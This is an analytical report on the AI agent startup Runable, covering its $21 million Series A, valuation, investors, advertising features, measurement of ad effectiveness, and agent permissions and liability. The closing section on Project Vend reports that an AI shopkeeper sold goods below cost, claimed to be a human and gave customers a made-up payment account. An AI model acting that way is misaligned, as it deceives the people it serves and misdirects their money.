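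Suppose that, in the example above, Runable charges 20% less, so that it earns 80 cents instead of a dollar, and each customer uses three times as many tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the company spends 45 cents to earn that 80 cents, a healthy margin of 44%. If they become only three times cheaper, it spends $1.50 and is worse off than before. Cheaper inference could therefore repair the margin, but only if Runable keeps much of the saving. Its August plans suggest that, for now, it would rather attract customers with low prices.

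## August 2026: the Series A, its investors and its stated uses

Runable can sell below cost only as long as someone covers the difference. For now, the four investors in its $21 million round of 26 August 2026 are doing so. Susquehanna Venture Capital and Nexus Venture Partners co-led the round, and two existing shareholders, Together Fund and Array VC, also invested. *AI agent platform Runable raises $21-M*, an entry in Venture Intelligence's Indian database of private investments, lists the same amount and investors.

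### What the investors bought

Pulse 2.0 and SiliconANGLE don't give a valuation. Blanco puts it at $65 million post-money. If the whole $21 million bought new shares, the rest follows:

pre-money valuation = $65 million − $21 million = $44 million

share sold in the round = $21 million ÷ $65 million ≈ 32%

A founder who owned 40% of Runable before the round would own about 27% afterwards. The four investors together hold more than 32%, because two of them already had shares.

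If the investors spent $3 million of the $21 million on existing shares at the same price, they would still have bought 32% of the company, but the pre-money valuation would have been $47 million.

Runable sold 32%, a large share for a Series A. In Walker's data from Carta, the median Series A diluted existing holders by 18%. To raise $21 million by selling 18%, Runable would have needed a post-money valuation of about $117 million. At $65 million, an 18% stake would have brought in only $11.7 million. Runable sold a larger share because it raised more than the median company, at a valuation below the $80 million median.

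There are several possible reasons. Carta's customers are mostly American, and investors may pay less for a company in Bengaluru. They may also have wanted a discount because gross margin was negative, or because the oldest March subscriptions were only five months old. Or the founders may have cared more about how much they raised than about the valuation, which would make sense for a company that loses money on its customers.

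The amount is ordinary for a startup connected with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported a $30 million Series A for Runlayer, which sells companies a way to control how their employees use agents. Euno, which gives companies' agents background on their data, raised $23 million in September, according to Dina's *Euno raises $23m to feed AI agents the context they lack* (2026), and didn't disclose its revenue either. Restate, a Berlin company whose software keeps agents running through failures, raised $20 million, according to Dina's *Restate raises $20m Series A from Singular for AI agent infrastructure* (2026). All three sell to businesses that run their own agents, so their rounds are a better guide to investors' general interest in agents than to what a company serving cleaning firms is worth.

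It is less clear how the four investors divided the $21 million. By June 2026, two months before the announcement, the startup directory NeuronFeed was crediting Nexus with "upwards of $10M". That would be about half the round, which is normal for one of two lead investors, and would buy at least 15% of the company at the reported valuation. Startup directories often copy from other websites, so the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, Nexus had probably agreed to invest well before August.

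It is also unclear which legal entity sold the shares. Findstack lists the company behind the product as Runable, LLC, registered in Dover, Delaware. Venture funds usually prefer corporations, because an LLC issues membership interests instead of ordinary shares. The investors may have bought shares in a parent company, or Runable may have changed its legal form for the round.

### The multiple of revenue

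Runable's $65 million valuation is 32.5 times the $2 million in ARR it reported in March. The two figures are about five months apart, so this multiple does not establish that the investors paid a very high price. The table shows how the multiple varies with Runable's ARR at the time the investors agreed to the price.

| ARR when the investors agreed to the price | Subscribers needed at $20 a month | Valuation divided by ARR |
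|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 4,200 | 65 |
| $2 million | about 8,300 | 32.5 |
| $5 million | about 20,800 | 13 |
| $10 million | about 41,700 | 6.5 |

Kumar has declined to give current revenue, so outsiders don't know which row is closest, though the investors almost certainly did. If Nexus had committed by June, the March figure may be fairly close to the one it saw, and 32.5 would be a better guide than it first appears.

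Without the $21 million in new cash, the investors valued the business at $44 million, or 22 times the March ARR.

Even an up-to-date revenue multiple would leave out the cost of earning that revenue. Investors who pay the same multiple for Runable as for a software company with a healthy gross margin must expect Runable's margin to improve greatly or its revenue to grow much faster.

### The investors and their reasons

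Susquehanna Venture Capital is the venture arm of Susquehanna International Group, an American trading firm. Its investment adviser Sai Araveti argues that AI has made starting a business almost free but that running one is still expensive. In Araveti's view, Runable gives a two-person business some of the advantages of a much larger team.

Nexus Venture Partners invests in young AI, business software and consumer product companies in India and the United States. Its partner Jishnu Bhattacharjee told the press that most AI tools "stop at output", but that businesses need customers, revenue and "cash in the bank".

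NeuronFeed describes Together Fund as "operator-led", meaning its partners have run companies themselves. Together Fund co-founder Shubham Gupta expects the lasting value in AI to come from helping people run their businesses, and says 95% of this concerns customers, revenue and operations. He doesn't explain where the 95% comes from.

Array VC, a seed investor in San Francisco, has no statement among those in Pulse 2.0.

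All three statements make nearly the same argument as Kumar, that AI has made building easy and so the money is in what comes after. Kumar may have persuaded the investors, or one person may have edited the whole press release. The argument is a reasonable case for building such a product, but it doesn't show whether Runable has succeeded. If businesses need outcomes, the obvious evidence would be the number of customers the agent has found for its users or the amount those customers spent, and none of the investors gives either figure. Gupta comes closest by citing "thousands of users", but people can run a business on a product that brings them no customers.

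Investors often praise startups in funding news. Fortune reported that the investor Vinod Khosla wanted "to buy every available dollar of the round" when Runlayer raised money. Another firm, Felicis, led that round.

Together Fund's investment is better evidence than the praise. The firm had followed Runable since the idea stage and presumably knew things a newcomer would have had to ask about. But an early backer has a reason to invest again whatever it thinks, because new investors may worry if it stays out. The two leads' decision is more informative about the price, because Together Fund would have been marking up its own shares if it had set the valuation alone.

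Venture funds expect to lose money on many of their investments and earn it back on a few, so an investor can back Runable without thinking it will probably succeed. Suppose an investor thinks Runable has a one-in-eight chance of being worth $650 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome is about $81 million, so buying at a $65 million valuation makes sense despite the seven-in-eight chance of losing everything. This example leaves out later dilution and the years of waiting, which would both make the investment less attractive.

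This round's investors would get all their money back in any sale above $21 million, about a third of the reported valuation, if they have the usual right to be repaid first and no debts or other shareholders rank ahead of them.

### Where the money is supposed to go

Runable plans to use part of the money to add marketing channels, measure campaign results in more depth, and have the agent start fixing campaigns without waiting for the owner to ask. The agent can already advertise on ChatGPT, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and Meta's platforms, according to Pulse 2.0, which doesn't name the new channels. The rest of the money is for Runable Academy and hiring in engineering, machine learning, product, growth and support.

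SiliconANGLE adds that Runable wants to "reach more enterprise outfits". This is probably loose wording, since the rest of the article is about small businesses. "Enterprise" usually refers to large companies, and targeting them would be a considerable change for a product that had no team accounts in May.

Neither Pulse 2.0 nor SiliconANGLE reports how much will go to each purpose, or by when. The list also omits the cost of subsidizing customers' AI use, which may be Runable's largest expense.

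Runable can afford many more engineers, but it can't afford many more customers if its gross margin stays at minus 50%. As an illustration with invented numbers, if Runable doubled its August team of 15 and each person cost $80,000 a year, the $21 million would cover the $2.4 million annual payroll for almost nine years. If ARR also grew to $20 million at the same margin, serving customers would lose another $10 million a year, and the money would run out in about 20 months.

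Runable's team of 15 is small for 1.5 million registered users, at about 100,000 accounts per employee. Findstack lists the team at 11 to 50 people, which is consistent with 15. The agent does much of the work that a web agency would give to staff, and most accounts probably need no attention from employees.

Support is harder to automate. In May Runable promised replies within two hours on Discord, a chat service, and asked users to write in if it had charged them for a failed operation, so that it could investigate. If one account in a thousand raised a question each week, Runable would get 1,500 questions a week, or 100 for every employee, including the two founders. Advertising will probably make the questions more urgent than those about, say, fonts, because a cleaning firm whose ads are running in the wrong town loses money while it waits for help.

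### Runable Academy

Runable Academy is a free programme that teaches business owners how to build and grow a business. Rediff calls it a "module", which could mean a course or a part of the product. Runable plans to scale it up, so some version must have existed by August. The company may have launched it over the summer, since Runable's FAQ from May doesn't mention it, but the FAQ may just have left it out. Pulse 2.0 describes the programme's purpose but doesn't mention any lessons, teachers or start date.

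A school may be useful even for a product that asks for no technical skill, since at least one other AI company has found that its users need teaching. Astrocade lets people make video games by describing them. *Astro Academy* (2026) says the company learned almost as soon as it launched that "it still takes skill to put it to good use". When anyone can make a game, many of the games are poor. A cleaning firm's owners face a similar problem if they can get a website in an afternoon but don't know what would persuade a visitor to book.

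The Academy could also save Runable money if it taught people to write more precise requests, because vague ones take more messages and so use more tokens per site.

The other commercial reason is to win and keep customers. Bizzby, which sells small businesses a team of AI agents, offers its customers ten free courses in which every lesson ends with a task for the agents. Once an owner finishes the marketing course, an agent called Maya starts running the campaigns. Nothing public shows that Runable Academy works this way, but it would be an obvious design. The cleaning firm's owners might cancel once their site is up, but a lesson on local advertising would give them a reason to stay and a first campaign to run.

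Keeping users helps Runable only if they pay more than they cost. The Academy may also attract people who never pay, because the August free plan is generous enough that for many people "free is not a trial here," according to Findstack.

Selling and teaching can conflict. If the cleaning firm is already fully booked, the best advice may be to raise prices or hire a third cleaner, and to spend nothing on advertising. By saying so, Runable would be talking a customer out of the service it most wants to sell.

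Owners can learn some of this elsewhere. Anthropic's *AI Fluency for Small Businesses* covers how staff can work with AI in customer service, back-office work and supply chains. Like Runable, Anthropic has products to sell, and it supplies some of Runable's models, but its course is about working with AI in general. Runable describes its own course as help with building and growing a business.

Pulse 2.0 gives no figures for how many people have taken the Academy's lessons, finished them or found more customers afterwards. Even favorable figures could mislead, because owners who make time for a course are probably more determined than those who don't, and might have done better anyway. Runable could test this fairly cheaply by inviting a random half of its new users to the Academy, then comparing how many in each half are still paying six months later and how much their sales have grown.

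## The plan to find customers: how an agent runs, measures and repairs advertising

Runable's move into advertising follows from Kumar's argument that building has become the easy part. If many companies sell agents that build a booking site in an afternoon, the site will be worth little by itself. In SiliconANGLE, Kumar also describes small businesses as "outgunned by companies with bigger teams and bigger budgets", and he thinks better tools can fix that.

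The strongest part of the argument is probably its implication that an agent can undercut a marketing agency. Setting up a campaign takes about the same work whether the client spends $1,000 or $100,000 on advertising. In *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform*, Rijo (2026) cites Premier Cru, a six-person wine agency, which says a Google search campaign that would have taken 14 hours to build took two in a chat with an AI tool. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, the labour cost falls from $700 to $100. Few owners would pay $700 to set up $1,000 of advertising, but $100 is reasonable, and a month of Runable's Pro plan cost $20 in August. This is one agency's account of one campaign, so the usual saving could be much smaller.

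A campaign that costs little to set up can still lose money. Whether the cleaning firm comes out ahead depends mostly on how many customers the advertisements bring in, which is much harder to find out than an agency's fee.

### The channels, and how much works today

Runable offers paid campaigns on five platforms, which suit different jobs. A search advertisement on Google reaches someone already looking for a cleaner, while an advertisement on TikTok or Meta's Instagram interrupts someone who probably isn't. LinkedIn makes more sense for a firm that wants to clean offices.

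ChatGPT Ads is the newest of the five. OpenAI began letting American businesses buy ads directly in May, a change that Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) describes as most important for smaller firms that can't afford big agencies. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, reports tens of thousands of advertisers and $1 billion in annualized advertising revenue. Direct buying opened in India that day, five days after Runable's announcement. If there were fewer than 100,000 advertisers, they were spending more than $10,000 a year each on average, though a few large companies may account for much of that.

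The product was still basic when the advertising trainer Jon Loomer tried it for a week. His *ChatGPT Ads Limitations, AI Instant Forms, and More* calls the simplicity mostly refreshing but the experience mostly underwhelming. A cleaner with no interest in advertising may like having few settings, but that also leaves an agent less to improve.

Runable's unpaid marketing includes writing and scheduling posts for Instagram, LinkedIn, X and TikTok, and monitoring competitors and what people say about the business. It also includes search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing a website so that it ranks higher in unpaid search results, and answer engine optimization (AEO), which means changing a business's online material to get AI chatbots to mention it in their answers. The cleaning firm might state in plain text which towns it serves, what a two-hour clean costs and whether it works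 on Saturdays, so that a chatbot can use these details when somebody asks for a weekend cleaner nearby.

There is some evidence that such changes work. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) tested nine ways of rewriting web pages and measured how much of an AI-written answer drew on each page. Adding statistics, quotations and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords did little. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, and the study measured visibility, which may not lead to bookings.

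Runable's own pages from the spring support its advertising claims less well than its website claims. Its March 2026 documentation offered to do "literally any online work you don't want to do", but the worked example was the daily Gmail check, and the documentation didn't mention advertising. In *Introducing Runable 2.0*, Hazra lists search optimization and visitor statistics as built-in parts of every site. A voice assistant can also question a site's visitors and record the answers of likely customers. These features help a firm make more of the visitors it already has. Hazra also gives scores on four benchmarks, including 92.1% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, but none of the four tests advertising.

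Findstack's review, updated in November 2026, lists ten types of output, from websites to audio, but not advertising campaigns. A separate feature list on the same page includes automated campaign setup and budget recommendations. That list also includes API access, which Findstack couldn't confirm, so the list is weak evidence for the advertising features.

The claim that the agent already runs paid campaigns therefore rests mainly on the August announcement. It is technically plausible, since by November Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X offered official connections for AI agents, according to Bhavin M. (2026) in *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking a language model to other software. LinkedIn and ChatGPT Ads aren't among those platforms, so Runable presumably reaches them in another way. Rijo (2026) reported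 in *Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default* that more than 6,000 customers had used Supermetrics' own connector since February. Running a campaign by chat is now fairly ordinary, but how well Runable's agent does it is still unknown.

SiliconANGLE adds that customers need no advertising account. Runable may create one for them or use its own. Rijo (2026) reports in *Base44 gains native Google Ads campaign management inside its chat builder* that Base44, a rival app builder, automatically creates a Google Ads account, takes the pictures and text from the customer's app, and bills through the website company Wix. Not having to set up an account saves owners time, but it could also leave them dependent on Runable's summary of the results if they can't open the account to check them.

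The repairs that the agent starts by itself were still only a plan in August.

### A campaign from the budget to the first adjustment

Suppose the cleaning firm's owners have $1,000 for a month of advertising and make $90 on each new customer before advertising costs. They need 12 extra customers to come out ahead.

The agent first has to set a goal, because the platform optimizes for whatever goal it is given. It shows the ads to people who are likely to click if the goal is visits, and to people who are likely to book if the goal is bookings. Owners want bookings, but these give the platform far fewer examples to learn from.

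The agent then sets the audience by limiting the campaign to towns the cleaners can reach and, on Google, to searches such as "house cleaner near me". Within those limits, the platform largely determines who sees the advertisement, using its data about each person.

The agent then writes a headline, picks a photo and links to the booking page. Google can do this too, with mixed results. The agency Seer Interactive says Google's AI Max feature wrote one client's ad text from hidden image descriptions on the client's website, with "unfortunate results". Another setting lets Google send visitors to a page the advertiser didn't choose, which may be outdated. An agent that built the site should know which pages are current and could exclude the rest.

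Whenever someone searches, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest offer per click doesn't necessarily win, because the platform earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks. In a simplified version, it ranks each advertiser by:

expected payment per showing = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

If one visitor in a hundred books, a click is worth up to 90 cents to the cleaning firm. Suppose the firm bids 90 cents and 3% of people who see its advertisement click. Its score is then 2.7 cents. A rival bids $1.50, but only 1% click, so its score is 1.5 cents. The cleaning firm wins and pays just enough to match the rival's score, which is 50 cents a click. Its $1,000 buys 2,000 clicks and about 20 bookings.

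The auction also exposes a weakness in Kumar's view that small firms mainly lack tools, because when both firms have better tools, much of the benefit can go to the platform. If the rival gets an agent too and its new advertisement draws clicks from 1.6% of viewers, its score rises to 2.4 cents. The cleaning firm still wins but now pays 80 cents a click, so the same $1,000 brings 12 or 13 bookings.

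To count bookings, the agent adds a small piece of code to the site that sends the advertising platform a signal when a visitor books. The platform matches the booking to an earlier click and credits the advertisement. Runable is well placed to set this up because it built the site and holds the bookings database. Customers who see the advertisement and then phone won't be counted unless somebody records how they found the firm.

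Finally, someone adjusts the campaign by raising a bid, dropping a search term or replacing a photo. The platforms automate much of this as well. Wix's *Introduction* to its tools for Google campaigns describes Smart campaigns as "auto-managed by Google" and Performance Max campaigns as spreading advertisements over several of Google's channels. Google and Meta can set bids themselves once they know what the advertiser will pay for a customer.

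Google and Meta are also adding their own agents. Google has announced Ask Advisor, which takes requests as broad as finding new customers for a business. Meta lets advertisers create and edit campaigns from ChatGPT or Claude, according to the newsletter writer Kole. TechWyse's *Meta AI Moves Into Campaign Analysis, Putting Ads Decisions in the Chat* reports that Meta's own assistant can analyse a campaign's results and repeat the review on a schedule.

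Runable's agent may therefore have little to add within a single platform. It has more to offer across platforms, because Google has no reason to tell the owners to move their budget to Instagram or to stop advertising. It can also repair the site when visitors arrive but don't book. Both jobs require a reliable measure of what the advertising brings in.

### Why twenty customers may be only eight

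At the end of the month, the platform credits the campaign with all 20 new customers the firm gained in the area where it advertised. That works out to $50 per customer, and the owners seem to have made $800.

The platform has assigned each sale to the advertisement or channel thought to have caused it, which is called attribution, based on the customer having clicked before booking. But some of these customers would have booked anyway. For example, a customer might search for the firm by name after a neighbour recommended it, then click the advertisement because it is the first thing on the page.

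Suppose the firm also works in a second area, similar to the first in size, income and past bookings, where it didn't advertise and gained 12 new customers in the same month. The first area would presumably also have produced about 12 without advertising, so about 8 of its 20 new customers were incremental, meaning they would not have come without the advertisement.

apparent gain = 20 × $90 − $1,000 = $800

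cost per incremental customer = $1,000 ÷ 8 = $125

actual result = 8 × $90 − $1,000 = −$280

The owners have lost $280 on a campaign that looked like a clear success. If customers tend to come back, each one brings in more profit, and the campaign may still make money. At a profit of $150 per customer, the same 8 customers would leave the owners $200 ahead.

The error matters more when an agent acts on it. Replit's instructions for its own agent suggest a weekly job that ranks advertisements by measures such as cost per acquisition, the spending divided by the customers gained, to decide which to expand and which to pause. This is common practice and sounds sensible. But suppose the cleaning firm's $1,000 paid for two advertisements:

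| Shown to people who search for | Spending | Credited customers | Cost per credited customer | Incremental customers | Cost per incremental customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's name | $200 | 10 | $20 | 1 | $200 |
| "House cleaner near me" | $800 | 10 | $80 | 7 | about $114 |

An agent that ranks advertisements by credited customers would move money to the first one, which looks four times as good as the second but is actually worse. The reported cost per customer would fall, and the owners would think their advertising had improved, even though they were paying to reach people who had already chosen their business.

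A customer who clicks a firm's ad on Instagram and later clicks one on Google may appear in both companies' reports. An agent with access to the bookings database could at least notice when the reports add up to 30 customers and the firm has only 20. It would have more trouble with AEO, because someone who reads the firm's name in a chatbot's answer and then searches for it on Google will look like a customer gained through Google.

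Then there is chance. The firm might have gained 16 customers in one area and 15 in the other just by luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If customers arrive independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum:

standard error = √(20 + 12) ≈ 5.7

One month of data cannot settle whether the campaign brought in extra customers. The gap of 8 is about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as real. The 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 to 19 incremental customers. At the top of that range the campaign made $710, and at the bottom it added no customers.

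If every month looked like this one, the owners would need two months of data to reach 2 standard errors and conclude that the advertising had an effect. To show that it was losing money, they would have to distinguish 8 customers from the 11.1 needed to break even, a much smaller gap than between 8 and zero. That would take about 13 months and $13,000 of advertising.

### What experiments on advertising have found

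The cleaning firm is an invented example, but eBay ran a similar test on a very large scale. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis describe it in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). In 2012 eBay stopped paying for advertisements beside searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept paying on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the visits those advertisements had brought came through the unpaid results instead, at no charge to eBay.

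eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements in about 30% of American metropolitan areas for some two months, and sales there hardly changed. Ordinary statistical comparisons of spending and sales had implied a return of well over 1,000%. The experiment gave minus 63%.

eBay lost 63% of what it spent on these advertisements, but a two-person cleaning firm could easily do better because most people in its own town haven't heard of it. Nearly everyone in America had heard of eBay, and most of the spending went on frequent customers who needed no reminder, though the advertisements did influence new and infrequent buyers. The lesson about paying for searches for one's own name applies more directly to a small firm, unless a competitor is buying advertisements on those searches.

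An agent could skip the experiment and compare people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't, but this often gives the wrong answer, even with as much data as platforms have about their users. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested such methods on 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million observations of users. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld the advertisement from a random group, so the researchers knew the true effect and could check the other methods against it. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

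A follow-up by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median experiment found an increase of 5%, while the better of two statistical methods put the median at 24%. The platform tends to show advertisements to people who are already likely to buy, and even 5,000 facts weren't enough to correct for this. Runable's agent will have far fewer facts, so it is unlikely to be able to work out from the platform's reports how many extra customers the advertising brought in.

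Even large experiments can give imprecise estimates of advertising returns. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), by Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, examines 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a company couldn't tell whether a campaign had lost half its cost or made a profit of the same amount.

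Their typical retail case shows why. A campaign costs 14 cents per person, and purchases vary between people with a standard deviation of $75. At a 50% profit margin, the campaign breaks even if it raises average purchases by 28 cents per person and returns 25% if it raises them by 35 cents. Detecting that 7-cent difference when purchases vary so much takes about nine million people in each group. The figures differ for a local firm because one regular customer matters much more to it, but it also has only a few thousand households to advertise to.

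Research on AI-made advertising has mostly measured whether people click, which is easier. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a language model on records of which advertisements drew clicks. In a ten-week test covering nearly 35,000 advertisers, it raised the click rate by 6.7% compared with an earlier model that had only imitated good examples. That gain is worth a lot to Meta, but if the extra visitors booked as often as the others, the cleaning firm would go from 20 credited customers to about 21, and its owners wouldn't notice the difference.

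In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had more than 2,000 people make ads for a think tank, some paired with another person and some with an AI agent. People with an AI partner produced more per person and wrote better text, while the human pairs made better images. When the researchers showed the ads about five million times on social media, the two groups' ads performed about equally well. Image models have improved since, so the AI teams might do better now. Even so, the result is better evidence that an agent lowers advertising costs than that it makes ads more effective.

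### What an agent can repair by itself

The most convincing part of Runable's plan is finding faults that can be detected without statistics. If the link in an advertisement leads to an error page, the agent can find out by opening it, and every hour it waits costs the owners money. The same goes for a missing photo, a rejected advertisement, a failed payment, a campaign set to the wrong town, or a price that differs from the one on the site. According to Kole, Meta's connector also checks whether the tracking code is sending usable signals. An agent that looked for these faults every hour would monitor advertising more closely than most owners and quite a few agencies do.

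Even simple repairs can go wrong. OpenAI's help page on launching ChatGPT campaigns warns advertisers who upload many advertisements in one file that some rows may have failed even if the upload finished. Sending the whole file again can duplicate the advertisements that succeeded. An agent that retries after every error would make this mistake, so it has to check which advertisements already exist before trying again.

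A lack of bookings is harder to interpret. A firm that averages 20 bookings a month gets none on about half of days and has roughly a 14% chance of getting none in any given three days. The chance of a whole week without one is about 1%, so by then something is probably broken. The agent could avoid the wait by making a test booking and cancelling it.

Most of the other adjustments require judgments about cause, such as which photo to keep, whether to try TikTok, or whether to advertise at all. Suppose the firm runs four equally good advertisements that average five customers a month each. By luck alone, the best will typically beat the worst by four or five customers. An agent that pauses the worst performer every month will be reacting to noise, even though it looks busy and always has an improvement to report.

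The platforms' own comparison tools don't fully solve this. *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz, 2025) shows that when an advertiser tests two advertisements against each other, the platform may steer each one to the people most likely to respond to it. If a photo of a clean kitchen beats a photo of the van, the kitchen may be the better photo, or the platform may have found it a better audience. The owners can still use the result to choose between the two on that platform, but they may learn nothing about what their customers like.

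To judge whether advertising pays, the agent has to withhold it from some people or places. It could advertise in one town and not another, or run the campaign only in randomly chosen weeks, and count all new bookings regardless of how many the platform attributes to the ads. For a single firm this would often take a year or more, as in the example above, and by then prices, the season and competition would have changed.

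Runable could pool its customers' results, which none of them can do alone. If 1,000 firms like this one each compared two areas for a month, and the average gap were the same, the estimate would be 8 incremental customers per firm, give or take about 0.35. That would settle whether such advertising pays for the average cleaning firm, though any particular firm could be well above or below that average. The agent could then start each new campaign from tested defaults, such as not bidding on the firm's own name, and change them only on strong evidence. The main obstacle may be commercial, because Runable would have to ask owners who came for more customers to go without advertising in half their area for a month, and then perhaps tell them that the advertising hadn't been worth buying.

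## When the agent spends money and contacts people: permissions, errors and law

Rolling back the sandbox won't recall an email, refund an ad click or undo a phone call. If Runable's agent puts the wrong price on a draft booking page, the cleaning firm's owners can correct it before any customer sees it, but once the agent has sent that price in 500 cold emails, they have to honor it or apologize.

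Volume makes this worse. An agent that gets one message in a hundred badly wrong is a good assistant for someone who reads every draft, but if it sends 500 emails without review, about five will be bad. Even emails without mistakes can harm the firm if recipients mark them as spam. Gmail tells senders to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%, so two complaints about 500 emails to Gmail users are too many. After that, the firm's booking confirmations may also start going to spam folders.

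Advertising is safer in that a budget can limit the loss. To spend $1,000 a month on Google ads, the owners would set a daily budget of about $33. Google may spend up to twice that on a busy day but no more than 30.4 times the daily budget in a month. If the agent enters $330 by mistake, the campaign can use up the month's money in three days. A limit protects the owners only if the agent can't change it.

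### The controls Runable documents

The clearest approval step Runable describes is in Plan Mode, where the agent waits for the owner to accept a written plan before it builds anything. That works well for a website, but Runable's documentation from spring 2026 doesn't explain whether owners see an advertisement before the agent buys space for it, or an email before the agent sends it. It also doesn't explain whether approving a campaign once covers everything the agent does afterwards. Runable's early Slack example isn't reassuring, because the scheduled workflow ran automatically once the user had set it up.

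The evidence for a spending limit is a remark by an investor, Sai Araveti of Susquehanna, who said the agent finds customers "within a budget the owner sets", according to Pulse 2.0. That may describe a firm limit, but Runable's documentation doesn't cover advertising budgets, so it is unclear whether the agent can raise the limit or whether the limit includes the credits the agent uses to manage the campaign.

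Running out of credits could also cause trouble. In June, Runable told customers to upgrade or wait for the next billing cycle if they ran out. If the cleaning firm's credits run out on the 20th, the advertisements might keep running for ten days with no agent checking them. Runable doesn't explain what would happen.

The stop button halts the agent immediately, but a live campaign runs on Google's or Meta's computers and continues until someone pauses it there. Runable doesn't document whether the button also pauses campaigns. If it doesn't, an owner who presses it could stop the agent before it fixes a problem with the campaign.

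Runable's permissions for Slack are better documented. In instructions with screenshots from April 2026, Runable explains that Slack asks the user to approve a list of permissions, that the user can choose which colleagues may use the agent, and that disconnecting the agent removes it from the workspace. The person who installed the agent pays for all use, so an owner who adds it to a busy workspace should restrict access first.

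Advertising accounts need finer permissions. In its instructions for connecting an AI agent, Meta lists separate permissions for reading advertising data and managing advertisements, but tells developers to request both, along with several others. An agent with only the reading permission could report on a campaign but couldn't spend money. Runable hasn't published which of these permissions it requests.

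Activity records matter most when someone complains. The owner would need to know whom the agent contacted, when, what it said and what permission it relied on. Owners can see the agent's steps in the conversation, but Runable says that deleting a chat removes all its associated data, so an owner clearing out old chats could delete the only evidence. Runable's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in February, says the company collects "actions taken within the platform", but to understand usage and improve the service. The policy lets users request a copy of their personal data, which is not the same as a log of calls and emails.

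Other companies describe stricter controls. The French AI company Mistral says in *Safety and approvals* that its agent asks for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Adspirer, which sells an advertising agent, says that new campaigns stay paused under a hard spending cap until the customer has reviewed them. Adwave takes the money from a prepaid wallet, and charges stop when the customer pauses. These are the vendors' own descriptions, but they tell a customer what to expect. A prepaid wallet is probably the best fit for a two-person firm, because the agent can't spend more than the balance, even by mistake.

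Approving everything would defeat the purpose of an agent. At 20 seconds each, reading 500 emails takes almost three hours. Owners could instead approve the list of recipients, the standard text and ten finished examples, then let the agent send the rest. They would miss some individual errors but catch a wrong price or a list full of people who had asked not to be contacted.

### Who pays for a mistake

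Runable's published refund rules concern credits. They don't address money the agent misspends, such as $990 on advertisements in the wrong town, and the credits used to set up that campaign might be worth only a few dollars.

Neither Runable's February privacy policy nor an earlier one covers advertising money, phone calls or compensation for an agent's mistakes. The February policy mentions enforcing "our terms", and the earlier one refers to a "Terms of Service", where a company would normally deal with losses.

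Software companies usually leave most of this risk with the customer. Runtime, another agent platform, provides its service "as is", doesn't promise that its agents' outputs will be accurate, and excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses as far as the law allows. Under such terms, the cleaning firm might get its subscription fee back, but it would struggle to get compensation for the bookings it lost while its advertisements ran in the wrong town. Runable's terms may be more generous, and an owner should read them before giving the agent a payment card.

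### Whose advertising account it is

Runable's customers can advertise with "no ad account needed", according to SiliconANGLE, but ChatGPT ads require one. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for ChatGPT advertising says all campaigns are created and managed in its Ads Manager, and OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* says the advertiser needs an account with a name, an icon, a billing profile and a payment method. Runable must therefore either open an account for each customer or use its own.

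Customers of the app maker Zeely can advertise through their own Meta account or select Zeely's partner account in the app. If they connect their own account, they control the campaigns and budgets and pay Meta directly, without an extra fee, according to Zeely's *How to launch a paid campaign using your Meta account*. The partner account is easier to start with, but customers who use it have less to take with them if they leave Zeely.

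An advertising account builds up a history, including which searches led to bookings, which advertisements failed and the data behind the platform's automatic bidding. The cleaning firm can stop using Runable and keep this history if the firm owns the account, but it may have to start again with an empty one if Runable owns it.

Whoever holds the account also controls the money. Google's *Create an account budget* describes a limit on spending over a set period for advertisers who pay by monthly invoice. Setting it requires access to the manager account that pays. If that account belongs to Runable, the cleaning firm has to trust Runable to set the limit.

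The worst case is a suspended advertising account. Platforms suspend accounts for misleading claims, unpaid bills or suspicious activity, and sometimes by mistake. If Runable's customers shared an account, one customer's advertisement for a miracle cure could stop every other customer's advertisements, and only Runable could appeal. Separate accounts would limit the damage better, although Google can also suspend accounts it considers related. A firm with its own account can at least appeal in its own name, but a suspension may still affect it after it leaves Runable.

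Runable hasn't published which arrangement it uses, who owns the data or whether a customer can take over the account. Business owners could learn a lot about this by asking for their own administrator login before the first campaign.

### What happened when agents ran businesses

Project Vend is the best-known trial of an agent handling real money. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

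Claudius lost money. Anthropic recalls in its report on the second phase that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

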